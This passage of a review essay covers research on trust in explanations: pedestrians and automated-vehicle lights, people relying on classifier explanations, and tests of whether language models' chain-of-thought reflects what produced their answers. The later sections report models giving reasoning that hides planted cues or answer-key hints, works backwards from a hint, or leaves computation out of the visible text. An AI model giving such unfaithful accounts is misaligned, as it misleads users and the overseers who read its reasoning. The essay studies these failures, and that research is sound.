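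In 12 of the earlier trials, the car had driven past at the same constant speed with its light off. Across the 53 people, that makes 636 encounters, and someone was on the road in four of them. The car's movement was the same, so the light must account for most of the difference. This baseline somewhat understates how often people walk in front of a car that isn't stopping, because the researchers had excluded seven people who did so repeatedly. They report that the results were generally the same with those people included.

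When the light was wrong, average trust fell to around 2 on a ten-point scale, then recovered on the next trial, though not completely. The half of participants for whom the light normally came on a second before the car began to brake trusted the car less over the 12 trials after the failure than they had before it, and also stepped out later. Lee and See's account suggests that trust should stay lower for several cases after a visible mismatch. This result gives that some support, though the lasting effect was much smaller than the initial drop.

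For the other half, the light normally came on a second after braking began. At the first failure, 9 of these 25 people were on the road, almost the same proportion as the 10 of 28 who were used to the early light. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the people used to the later light to be harder to mislead because, until then, the car had always been slowing by the time it lit up.

The groups differed only in trial 50, when the light failed again. Five people in the late-light group were on the road, but nobody in the early-light group was. The researchers speculate that the early-light group had learned to wait a moment and check that the car was slowing, while the late-light group had had little time to learn this. The numbers are small, but one bad experience clearly did not protect everyone.

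### When people watch the car

Other studies found that people relied mainly on the car's movement. Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians*, used a real car with a light band and varied how it braked. The car either braked gently from 45 metres away, braked hard from 45 metres and then crept forward, or braked hard from only 24 metres. The light helped most when the car was moving slowly enough not to be an obvious threat but fast enough to leave doubt about whether it would stop. When the light and the movement conflicted, people relied on the movement. Participants only judged whether they would cross and never stepped into the road.

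Lau, Wilbrink and Oehl (2024), in *Matching vs. Mismatching Signals of External Human-Machine Interface and Vehicle Kinematics*, reached a similar conclusion in virtual reality. They tested a small and a large vehicle in a space shared by cars and pedestrians. When the vehicle slowed down, a light that signalled yielding led people to start crossing earlier. When the light and the movement didn't match, people tended to rely on the movement, whatever the vehicle's size.

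A study of repeated malfunctions offers similar but less direct evidence. Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, showed 36 people videos of a car approaching through a car park at 15 kilometres an hour. Trust in the car's external display fell after several mismatches between its message and the car's movement. The researchers infer that people had also been watching the movement. Participants aged 65 or over rated the display more highly than younger ones throughout. Hensch and colleagues also cite earlier work in which older users adjusted their trust in a decision aid less after it failed. A visible mismatch may therefore correct some people's trust more than others'.

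### An online result in the other direction

Two years before the virtual-reality study, researchers at the same institute, the German Aerospace Center, had found nearly the opposite. In *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (2022), 149 people watched videos online and rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 7. A steady light meant only that the vehicle was driving itself, while a pulsing light meant that it was going to yield. These were the average ratings for the smaller vehicle:

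| | No light | Steady light | Pulsing "yielding" light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle slows down | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Vehicle keeps its speed | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |

The pulsing light gave a true signal when the vehicle slowed down and a false one when it kept its speed. Compared with no light, it raised willingness to cross by 1.8 points when true and by 1.7 when false. The results for a bus-sized vehicle were very similar. The light made people more willing to cross even when crossing was unsafe, much as explanations made the invented loan officers more compliant.

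The paper explains this with a psychological theory of persuasion that distinguishes thinking carefully about all the available information from responding quickly to whatever stands out. People may respond to a pulsing light because it stands out, and overlook the car's failure to slow down.

Oehl, Nordhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Highly Automated Vehicles’ Implicitly and Explicitly Communicated Intents to Interact with Pedestrians*, repeated the online experiment with Dutch and British participants and compared them with earlier samples from Germany, Japan and Singapore. When the signals conflicted, participants from all five countries showed what the researchers call "potentially dangerous overreliance on the explicit signal", though the extent varied slightly. The replication was also online, so it doesn't show whether people would do the same on a street.

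### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the papers describe their results. "Fell back on movement" describes a general tendency, which allows for many exceptions. In Leeds, 34 of the 53 participants were not on the road when the car passed, so most of them could also count as having relied on movement in the end. In the online ratings, the vehicle's movement made slightly more difference than the pulsing light, and people were less willing to cross in front of a vehicle that kept its speed and showed a false light than in front of one that slowed down without a light. Movement can have the larger influence on average while a false light still puts a substantial minority in danger.

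Chance may also explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Only four or five of Holländer's participants saw the green person on a car that didn't stop. Even if each had been as likely to be on the road as people in Leeds were (36%), there would have been an 11% to 17% chance that none of them were, so the two results don't clearly conflict.

The false light made online participants more willing to cross, even though they had no long record of seeing it be right. They saw the pulsing light in only four of their 12 videos, in random order, and it was false in two of them. Each video also ended with the vehicle still 11 metres away, so nobody saw how the encounter turned out. The Leeds participants had seen the light be right 18 times before it failed, which could explain the result there. But the researchers had told both groups beforehand what the light meant, and those instructions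 may be enough to create overreliance without a long record of good performance. Experience of a failure clearly mattered in Leeds, where the number of people on the road fell from 19 to 5.

I find the time available for checking a more promising explanation.

People may follow a false light when they have too little time to judge the car's movement. In Leeds the false light came on when the car was 38 metres away, which at 30 miles an hour left less than three seconds. In the online videos the light came on at 25 metres and the video stopped at 11, so people had less than two seconds to notice that the vehicle wasn't slowing. Holländer's car came into view 39 metres away but travelled at only 30 kilometres an hour, which allowed up to 4.7 seconds. The Leeds comparison of early and late lights doesn't contradict this explanation, because it varied what people were used to, not how much time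 they had when the light was false.

The task probably matters too. The German Aerospace Center's two experiments used the same three light conditions and two sizes of vehicle in a shared space, but people relied on the vehicle's movement in virtual reality and gave considerable weight to the light online. Braking is harder to see in a video on a home computer. The online researchers excluded 29 people from further analysis who had seen no change in the vehicle's movement or were unsure whether they had. Realism can't be the whole explanation, because the Leeds simulator was highly immersive. The Leeds researchers had also made their light brighter after people overlooked it in pilot tests. An experiment that varied only the time between the false light and the car's arrival would help to separate these explanations.

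### Matching signals and their limits

Researchers disagree much less about signals that match a car's behaviour. Dey and colleagues conclude that a car communicates its intention to yield most effectively when its light and its movement agree. Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, tested this with people who crossed in front of a real car they believed was driving itself. The yielding light led people to start crossing earlier. With the light on, people trusted the car more and felt safer when it braked early than when it braked late. The light was accurate in both cases, so its value depended partly on how soon people could see the car braking.

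A true message can also mislead. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024), a laboratory experiment, compared a display meaning "I am braking" with one meaning "I intend to yield to you". Participants watched videos of an approaching car and indicated when they would start to cross. They repeatedly took the braking message as a sign that the car would yield to them. The message was accurate and matched the car's visible behaviour, but it didn't imply that the car would yield. Participants rated the user experience of the two displays about equally, so the problem didn't show up in their ratings.

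Kaleefathullah and colleagues describe a similar case that could occur on real roads. A car may light up because it has detected a pedestrian further along the street and is going to stop for them. A nearer pedestrian could then step out in front of the car, even though the light correctly indicated that it was going to stop. Similarly, a loan officer who is correctly told that a model used income might infer that it used nothing else.

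Trust and reliance also recovered at different speeds in the Dresden experiment. After the car failed to yield, trust fell sharply and took some time to recover, but people soon went back to crossing as they had before, so for a while they relied on a car they trusted less. A researcher who measured only crossing would have missed this lingering loss of trust, and one who measured only trust might have expected people to stay on the pavement.

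Designers could also have the car display its confidence. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) compared such a display with trying to convey uncertainty through the car's movement. People preferred the display, which also communicated uncertainty more effectively, and they viewed the car more positively when it showed higher confidence. That would help if the confidence were justified, but a display of unjustified confidence would probably encourage people to cross in front of the car when it isn't safe.

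### What a pedestrian can see

These experiments support Lee and See's claim that trust suffers when people notice a conflict between message and behaviour. They also show that people do not always notice such a conflict, even when it is in plain view. A false light was harmless only to people who held back or checked the car's movement in time, and about a third of the Leeds participants did neither.

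Movement isn't a perfect check either. *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle* (2024) found that children relied too much on gradual slowing as a sign that a car without a display would yield. But braking is harder to fake than a light signal, because a car has to slow down to stop, while it can turn on a light whatever it is about to do. By Liao and Sundar's standard, that makes braking the more reliable signal.

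The experiments tested whether a message let people predict what the car would do, not whether it was faithful to the car's internal computation. If the software had planned to stop when it switched on the light, but the brakes then failed, the light would have been faithful and the pedestrian would still have been in danger. Braking confirms a yielding light, but a loan officer can't confirm the stated reason for a refusal by looking at the recommendation, because the reason is a claim about what caused that recommendation.

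A pedestrian who doubts the light can watch whether the car brakes and know within seconds whether the light was right. The loan officer who sees a false reason beside a single recommendation has no similar way to check it. The vehicle experiments are therefore most informative about explanations that people can compare with something else the system does.

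## Did matching explanations work better in earlier decision aids and classifiers?

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain and decided, with advice from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

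That explanation raised both trust and reliance, which was useful when the aid was good but also happened when the aid wasn't good enough to justify it. Based on Lee and See's account, this may have happened because faults surprise people less when they know about them beforehand. But the explanation described the aid in general, so it couldn't show the students which of its answers to reject, and neither could an overall accuracy figure. Most later experiments explained individual answers instead.

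### Three classifiers and three kinds of highlighting

Few experiments have varied both a system's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanations. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied both in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* ("fidelity" is their word for faithfulness). They used classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Their analysis covers 286 people, who acted as social media administrators and sorted tweets into offensive and inoffensive. Each person sorted 15 tweets alone, then sorted the same tweets again, described as "very similar" ones, with a classifier's verdict beside each. This showed the researchers which judgements people changed. Everyone then filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire.

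The three classifiers were right on 97%, 76% and 3% of tweets. The researchers made the worst one by training the best one on swapped labels. For each classifier, one group saw highlights on the four words that most influenced the verdict, a second saw highlights on four random words, and a third saw no highlights. To check the highlights, the researchers deleted all the other words and ran the classifier again. With only the most influential words left, it gave the same verdict on at least 97% of tweets. With only random words left, it did so on 72% to 77%, compared with about half if it had guessed.

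These were the average trust ratings, on a five-point scale:

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust much more than faithfulness did. Without highlights, trust fell by a full point from the best classifier to the worst. Trust differed clearly between faithful and random highlights only for the 76% classifier, by 0.4 points. Faithful highlights never raised trust above the level without highlights, and both kinds lowered it for the best classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expected humanlike reasons and even faithful highlights disappointed them, because the highlights reflected statistical patterns in the tweets.

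The paper also concludes that faithful explanations can't mislead people into trusting a bad classifier. This is weak reassurance, because the classifier was wrong about nearly every tweet and people could judge the tweets themselves. It would be much harder for people to notice the errors of a loan model that was wrong about one applicant in three.

The changes people made to their own answers tell a different story from the questionnaire. Each figure is a share of the opportunities people had to make that change:

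| | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% classifier: wrong answer corrected | 32% | 19% | 26% |
| 97% classifier: right answer abandoned | 36% | 17% | 6% |
| 76% classifier: wrong answer corrected | 27% | 19% | 33% |
| 76% classifier: right answer abandoned | 12% | 13% | 11% |

Faithful highlights made people more likely to follow the best classifier than random highlights did, whether it was right or wrong. With either classifier, people who saw no highlights changed their answers most selectively. But the best classifier made only about one error in each set of 15 tweets, and each group had about 32 people, so the 36% represents at most a dozen people. The researchers call their behavioural results ambiguous.

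The random words were also nonsensical as well as unfaithful. People may have objected to the nonsense, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people in an image-classification experiment underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, whatever accuracy they had observed. A faithful explanation could have the same effect if the system relies on features that no person would use.

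### Bogus and empty explanations

A language model's unfaithful explanations usually read well, so random highlights are a poor guide to their effects. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, studied "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but have no connection with how the system works. Eighty people each guessed whether ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last. They then saw predictions from a supposed AI system, which the researchers had rigged to be right half the time and to contradict nearly half of each person's guesses. Forty of them also saw explanations. For each one, the researchers picked a random line of the lyrics and asked ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most.

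Seven of the 40 people given bogus explanations switched to the system's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 given none. That difference could easily be chance, and the average rate of switching was 8% in both groups, so this is weak evidence that the explanations backfired. The people given explanations also had slightly more reason to keep their first guesses, since 70% of those guesses were right, compared with 63% in the other group.

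Of the 31 people who completed the trust questionnaire, those given explanations reported somewhat more trust (a median of −0.22 against −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2). Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although the researchers had told everyone that the system used only the artist, the country and the lyrics. No participant remarked on this mismatch. One participant noticed that explanations for different songs contradicted one another, and the loan officer would have to make the same kind of comparison.

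An explanation can also influence people when it gives them no information. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if the person gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new.

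Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, and a second saw "placebic" ones, such as a request for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third saw explanations that described the calorie calculations and how certain the system was. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four out of ten people did in each of the other two. Two people in the first group said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the second and all ten in the third.

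These groups were very small, and there was no correct choice of lunch, so the experiment measured compliance rather than appropriate reliance. The app also had no algorithm, so even the "real" explanations described a calculation that never took place. Eiband and colleagues therefore compared informative explanations with uninformative ones, neither of which were faithful.

### When a bad explanation persuades

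These results probably differ partly because some unfaithful explanations were easier to spot than others. Random highlights look wrong at a glance, but a reader would have to know how the system worked to object to a paragraph about a song's hopeful lyrics. This fits the prediction from Lee and See's theory that an unfaithful explanation will raise trust if nobody detects the problem.

The effect of an explanation also depends on how much attention people pay to it. When the favour in Langer's study was larger, people were more likely to agree if the reason was informative than if it was empty. Eiband and colleagues chose a low-risk task to resemble the small favour and left open whether empty explanations would work for a medical decision.

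A third possibility is that people resist an explanation once they have committed to an answer. Spillner and colleagues offered this as a reason so few of their participants switched, but their later experiment counts against it. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, and about half had to answer before they saw the AI's prediction. This group switched 35% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and accepted more wrong predictions than the people who saw the AI's answer immediately.

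The subject may therefore matter more than the order of events. I suspect people hold firmer opinions about a Eurovision song than about a stranger's exam record, and under Lee and See's theory, confident people should respond less to anything a system shows them.

*Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) raises the concern that engineers who try to explain a system as accurately as possible may still mislead people who have no opinion of their own to start from. If the system's answer is wrong, an accurate account of how it got there may give people a reason to believe it, particularly in tasks where they find it hard to judge the answer themselves.

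### More agreement, but no better decisions

Many early studies seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, re-examined eight of them and found that in all eight, the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. In a 2019 study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, for example, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. People alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. If people accept 10 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong advice from an AI that accurate, the formula for the invented loan officers gives a gain of 7.4 points.

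Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, noted that explanations in Lai and Tan's study had made people more willing to accept the AI's predictions, whether or not they were right. For their own experiments, they chose a task in which the AI had a smaller advantage over people than in Lai and Tan's. Participants saw census records and guessed whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right 75% of the time and people about 65%. In the first experiment, some participants saw how confident the AI was. They switched to its answer more often when its confidence was high, as they should have, but their final accuracy didn't improve. People and the AI tended to find the same cases difficult, so when the AI was unsure, people couldn't do much better.

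In the second experiment, participants saw a bar chart of how far each attribute had pushed the prediction up or down. The chart had no detectable effect on how often people switched or on their accuracy. This is weak evidence because only nine people saw the charts, but the paper gives a good explanation of why they might fail. A chart might show marital status as the main reason for predicting a high income, which sounds sensible but would often appear whether the AI was nearly certain or close to guessing. Readers could have worked out the AI's uncertainty by adding up the bars, since a total near zero meant low confidence, but the researchers doubt that this was obvious to people without training in machine learning.

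Zhang and colleagues found the rise in agreement in someone else's data but not in their own. Bansal and colleagues ran a larger test, with 1,626 people and three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews or Amazon book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the average participant. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

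On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights on the words supporting its answer reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks either.

This small overall difference combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had correctly judged the reviews the AI got wrong, so its mistakes were easy to see. Bansal and colleagues think participants noticed these mistakes and learned to depend on the AI less, though they caution that other differences between the tasks could be responsible.

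They also tested explanations whose form varied with the AI's reliability. The screen highlighted only the evidence for the AI's answer when the AI was confident, and the evidence for both answers when it was less confident. In each set of 50 reviews, the two-sided form accompanied seven of the AI's eight errors, so it carried information about when to be careful, like a weak version of Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation marks. People agreed with the AI less often when they saw the two-sided form, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve.

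One reason may be that the AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews with two-sided explanations, so someone who rejected its answer whenever she saw that form would have been wrong on those 18. Seeing that form could prompt people to look more closely, but they still had to judge the review themselves. In addition, the comparison group could already see the AI's confidence, which determined the form of the explanation.

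### Wrong scores with explanations to match

Two experiments from 2026 tested explanations that supported a system's wrong answers. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from their CVs, with help from a supposed algorithm. It scored three applicants accurately and rated the other three as 40% less suitable than they were. About half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as grades and English skills, had affected the score.

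For the inaccurate scores, the researchers made the bars too negative as well. One chart counted an applicant's final grade heavily against her, although the grade on her CV was above average. They intended the bars to help people, who could compare the chart with the CV and see that the algorithm was wrong.

People noticed many of the inaccurate scores. They were more likely to say an inaccurate score wasn't what they had expected than an accurate one, and this surprise accounted for the whole drop in their trust, which supports Lee and See's view of how trust falls. But the charts didn't add to the surprise. People who saw a chart felt they understood the algorithm better than people who saw none (3.04 out of 5, against 2.58), and they then stayed closer to the inaccurate scores. The charts made little difference for accurate scores.

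This effect on reliance was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in how far people departed from the inaccurate scores. It also came from an exploratory analysis, after the planned test did not show that explanations help people detect errors. Some of the paper's p-values are lower than its test statistics imply, but the results are still significant at the 5% level.

In the student experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the AI was wrong about four of the 15 students, and its explanations listed the three facts about each student that best agreed with its prediction. The explanations had no significant effect on overreliance. They raised reported trust among people who answered before seeing the AI's answer (an average of 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without) but lowered it among people who saw the AI's answer immediately (3.09 with and 3.25 without).

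The two experiments had different results on whether explanations made overreliance worse. This may be partly because job ratings from 0 to 100 can register a slight pull towards the system's answer that a choice between "graduate" and "drop out" would miss. But neither experiment found that explanations reduced overreliance, even though every explanation agreed with the answer beside it. In the recruitment study, a reader could see what was wrong with the chart just by checking the CV. An explanation that matches the system's output therefore isn't enough to improve reliance, and it may be harmful if people take the agreement as confirmation.

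### Faithfulness with accuracy held constant

Neither 2026 experiment can show whether faithfulness has an effect of its own, because the researchers simulated both systems and never showed participants an explanation that misreported the system. The tweet experiment varied faithfulness, but it changed plausibility at the same time.

A comparison within the review tasks comes closer to separating the two, although Bansal and colleagues designed it to test the explanations' quality, not their faithfulness. One group saw highlights from LIME, a widely used method for estimating which words influenced a model's prediction. Another saw short, convincing phrases that one of the researchers had chosen in favour of each answer. These phrases reflected a person's reading of the review, not the model's computation, so there was no reason to expect them to be faithful. Participants preferred the researcher's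 phrases, but the two groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly on the beer reviews (p = 0.19) or the book reviews (p = 0.43).

Faithfulness may still have made a difference. LIME only approximates the model, and the phrases may have been clearer, which could have hidden a disadvantage in something else. But each group had about 100 people, and scores on the beer reviews varied little from person to person, so I estimate that the experiment would probably have detected an advantage of three percentage points or more for the model's highlights.

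These studies provide no good evidence that faithfulness by itself improves reliance when accuracy is held constant. Its clearest benefit was that people trusted the 76% classifier more with faithful highlights than with random ones, but they trusted it as much with no highlights as with faithful ones. A proper test would compare faithful explanations with equally plausible unfaithful ones. Spillner and colleagues announced plans for such a test in 2023, but their 2026 experiment varied the order of decisions instead.

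## How often do language models' stated reasons match what produced the answer?

To compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones, researchers have to know which are which. Papenmeier and colleagues could check their highlights by deleting the rest of each tweet and running the classifier again. That check doesn't work for a written explanation about an applicant's income, and nobody can yet read a large language model's whole computation and compare it with the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it, edit the reasoning trace to see whether the answer changes, or measure how well the explanation predicts the model's other answers. For a few simple answers, they have also traced part of the computation inside the network.

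### Planting a cue

In a 2023 study that made the planted-cue test well known, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the models often picked that letter for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations argued in detail for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

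Young (2026) ran a version of this test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights in *Lie to Me*. Suppose a question asks for the most likely diagnosis in a medical case, and the model answers B. Young then asks the question again, adding a sentence that says a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject thinks the answer is C. C is a wrong answer that Young picked at random. Young counts the case only if the model switches to C, since the cue then probably changed the answer. The model's reasoning trace passes the test if it gives the professor's opinion as a reason for choosing C, and fails if it argues for C from the patient's rash without mentioning the professor.

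Young ran this cue 5,976 times, on 498 questions with each model. The answer switched to the professor's option 2,034 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the trace openly relied on the cue in 53.9% of those cases and didn't in the other 940 or so. A few of these switches may be due to chance, since Young ran each question without a cue only once and a model doesn't always repeat its answers.

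The rate depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging the cue. A model can mention the professor in its trace, set the opinion aside and still argue for C. Young's second method first searched for phrases that signal the cue, such as a statement that a professor believes something, and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three judging models. This method gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor cue.

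| Cue for the wrong answer | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose it before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears as the answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

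These cues follow a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which used questions from the same two tests, MMLU and GPQA, but found much lower rates. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's traces 39% of the time. Traces that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omission.

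With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, Young's 12 models averaged 69.7% for faithfulness, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8%, nearly double Chen's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The two studies therefore don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

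### What silence about a cue can mean

A trace that fails this test may be incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have confused unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write about a symptom that favours C, and that symptom might then lead it to answer C. The trace would include the symptom that influenced the answer but omit the opinion that led the model to mention it.

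To test for this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a cue's effect passes through the trace. Let p(question, trace) be the probability of the cued answer when the model reads a given question followed by a given trace. The "cued trace" is the one the model wrote after seeing the cue. Then:

direct effect = p(cued question, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(original question, cued trace) − p(original question, original trace)

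In a hypothetical example, answer C has a probability of 10% with the original question and trace. Adding the professor's opinion to the question while keeping the original trace raises the probability to 35%, so the direct effect is 25 points. Using the cued trace with the original question raises it to 40%, so the indirect effect is 30 points.

Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor cue affected answers indirectly, through the reasoning traces, even though the traces never mentioned the cue. This held for all three small models in their main experiments, on all three sets of questions. The result doesn't show that the traces were faithful, because a persuasive argument that the model made up to support the suggested answer could also make that answer more likely.

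Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer the same question many times. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor reached almost 90%, which they take as a sign that single traces are often incomplete. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be about 89%, but someone who read a single trace would still usually miss it. Repetition helped the small models much less when the cue was in metadata or consisted of black squares marking an option. The language model that checked for mentions was unreliable, but the researchers' other comparisons held up when they used only traces that contained none of the cue's words.

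Incomplete explanations can be as harmful as false ones. In the religion case that Arcuschin and colleagues found, a loan officer who read only about the debt ratio would have missed why the decision changed, even if the ratio did contribute to the decision.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the stated reasons match what produced the answer either. Barez and colleagues point out that a trace can mention the planted cue and still omit other influences or include steps that had no effect.

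### Changing the trace

Another way to test a trace is to alter it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television and 24% of those own at least four. In its trace, the model multiplied the two figures and reached the correct answer, 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

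The researchers also cut the model's reasoning traces short and asked for an answer immediately. On algebra problems, the model's answer with the full trace differed from its answer with no trace more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time. Without a trace, the model already got 82% to 96% of those science questions right, compared with 28% of the algebra problems, so it needed the trace less on the science questions.

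Two further tests checked for hidden uses of the trace. Replacing it with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over having no trace, so extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit. Rewording the trace made little difference, so the benefit probably didn't come from information hidden in the phrasing. But Barez and colleagues note that later researchers trained models that solved more problems with meaningless filler. A model can therefore do useful computation that doesn't appear in its visible text, at least after suitable training.

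Tests that edit a model's reasoning trace measure whether the trace influences the answer, not whether it gives a full and accurate account. An input such as a postcode could still shape a trace that never mentions it. The results are also hard to interpret. If deleting a step changes nothing, the step may have had no effect, or the network may have reached the same answer another way. If the answer does change, the reason may simply be that the edited text was unlike anything the model normally produces.

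Sometimes a reader can see that the written steps didn't produce the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without noting the correction. Anyone who followed the written steps would have got a different answer.

### Looking inside the network

The most direct test compares an explanation with the model's computation. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the network combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, in which one component responded to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. This is a valid way to check the sum, but the explanation left out the lookup.

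In another of their cases, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model's written reasoning looked like an ordinary derivation ending in 4. But the researchers could see inside the network that the model had worked backwards from the hint to produce an intermediate value that would lead to 4.

This is stronger evidence than an explanation that leaves out a cue, because it shows what the network did instead, but it comes from a handful of examples. The most detailed methods are too demanding to apply to every answer, and less demanding ones often show only that the network contains a piece of information, not that the information affected the answer. These methods can't yet provide an overall rate of faithfulness.

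### Predicting other answers

The planted-cue test also becomes less useful as models get harder to mislead, because fewer answers change. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether a model's explanation helps predict its answer in a similar case. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar person, who differed from the first in at most two characteristics. They made this prediction first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer.

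The researchers express the improvement as a share of the errors that an explanation could have removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33%. Across the 18 models, which included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Using reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users led to the same conclusions. Models sometimes answer the same question differently, which makes perfect prediction impossible, but this accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain was about 78% and the actual gain was 36%.

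The researchers tested whether the explanations contained information available only to the model that wrote them by replacing each one with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer (Claude 4.5 in place of GPT-5, for example). The model's own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information about the model's computation. But the substitutes achieved 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it came from having a sensible reason for the answer, which another model could supply without access to the computation.

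Even when explanations help on average, some can be badly misleading. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, considered a car that would hit four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

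In the main experiments, language models made the predictions, and people may use explanations differently. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), by Hong and Roth, tested both people and language models before and after they saw explanations. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

### Do traces mean what they seem to mean?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University doubt that traces, the text a model produces before its answer, are explanations at all. In *Position*, they want researchers to stop calling traces "reasoning" or "thinking". Developers typically reward a model during training for reaching the right answer without checking the trace, so the trace may help the model without having the meaning for it that a reader sees. For instance, readers tend to infer a sudden insight from the word "aha" in a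 trace, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the word only gives the model one more word to read. They worry that such wording gives people false confidence in the answers. Their argument is about raw traces, not the summaries and after-the-fact explanations that most users see.

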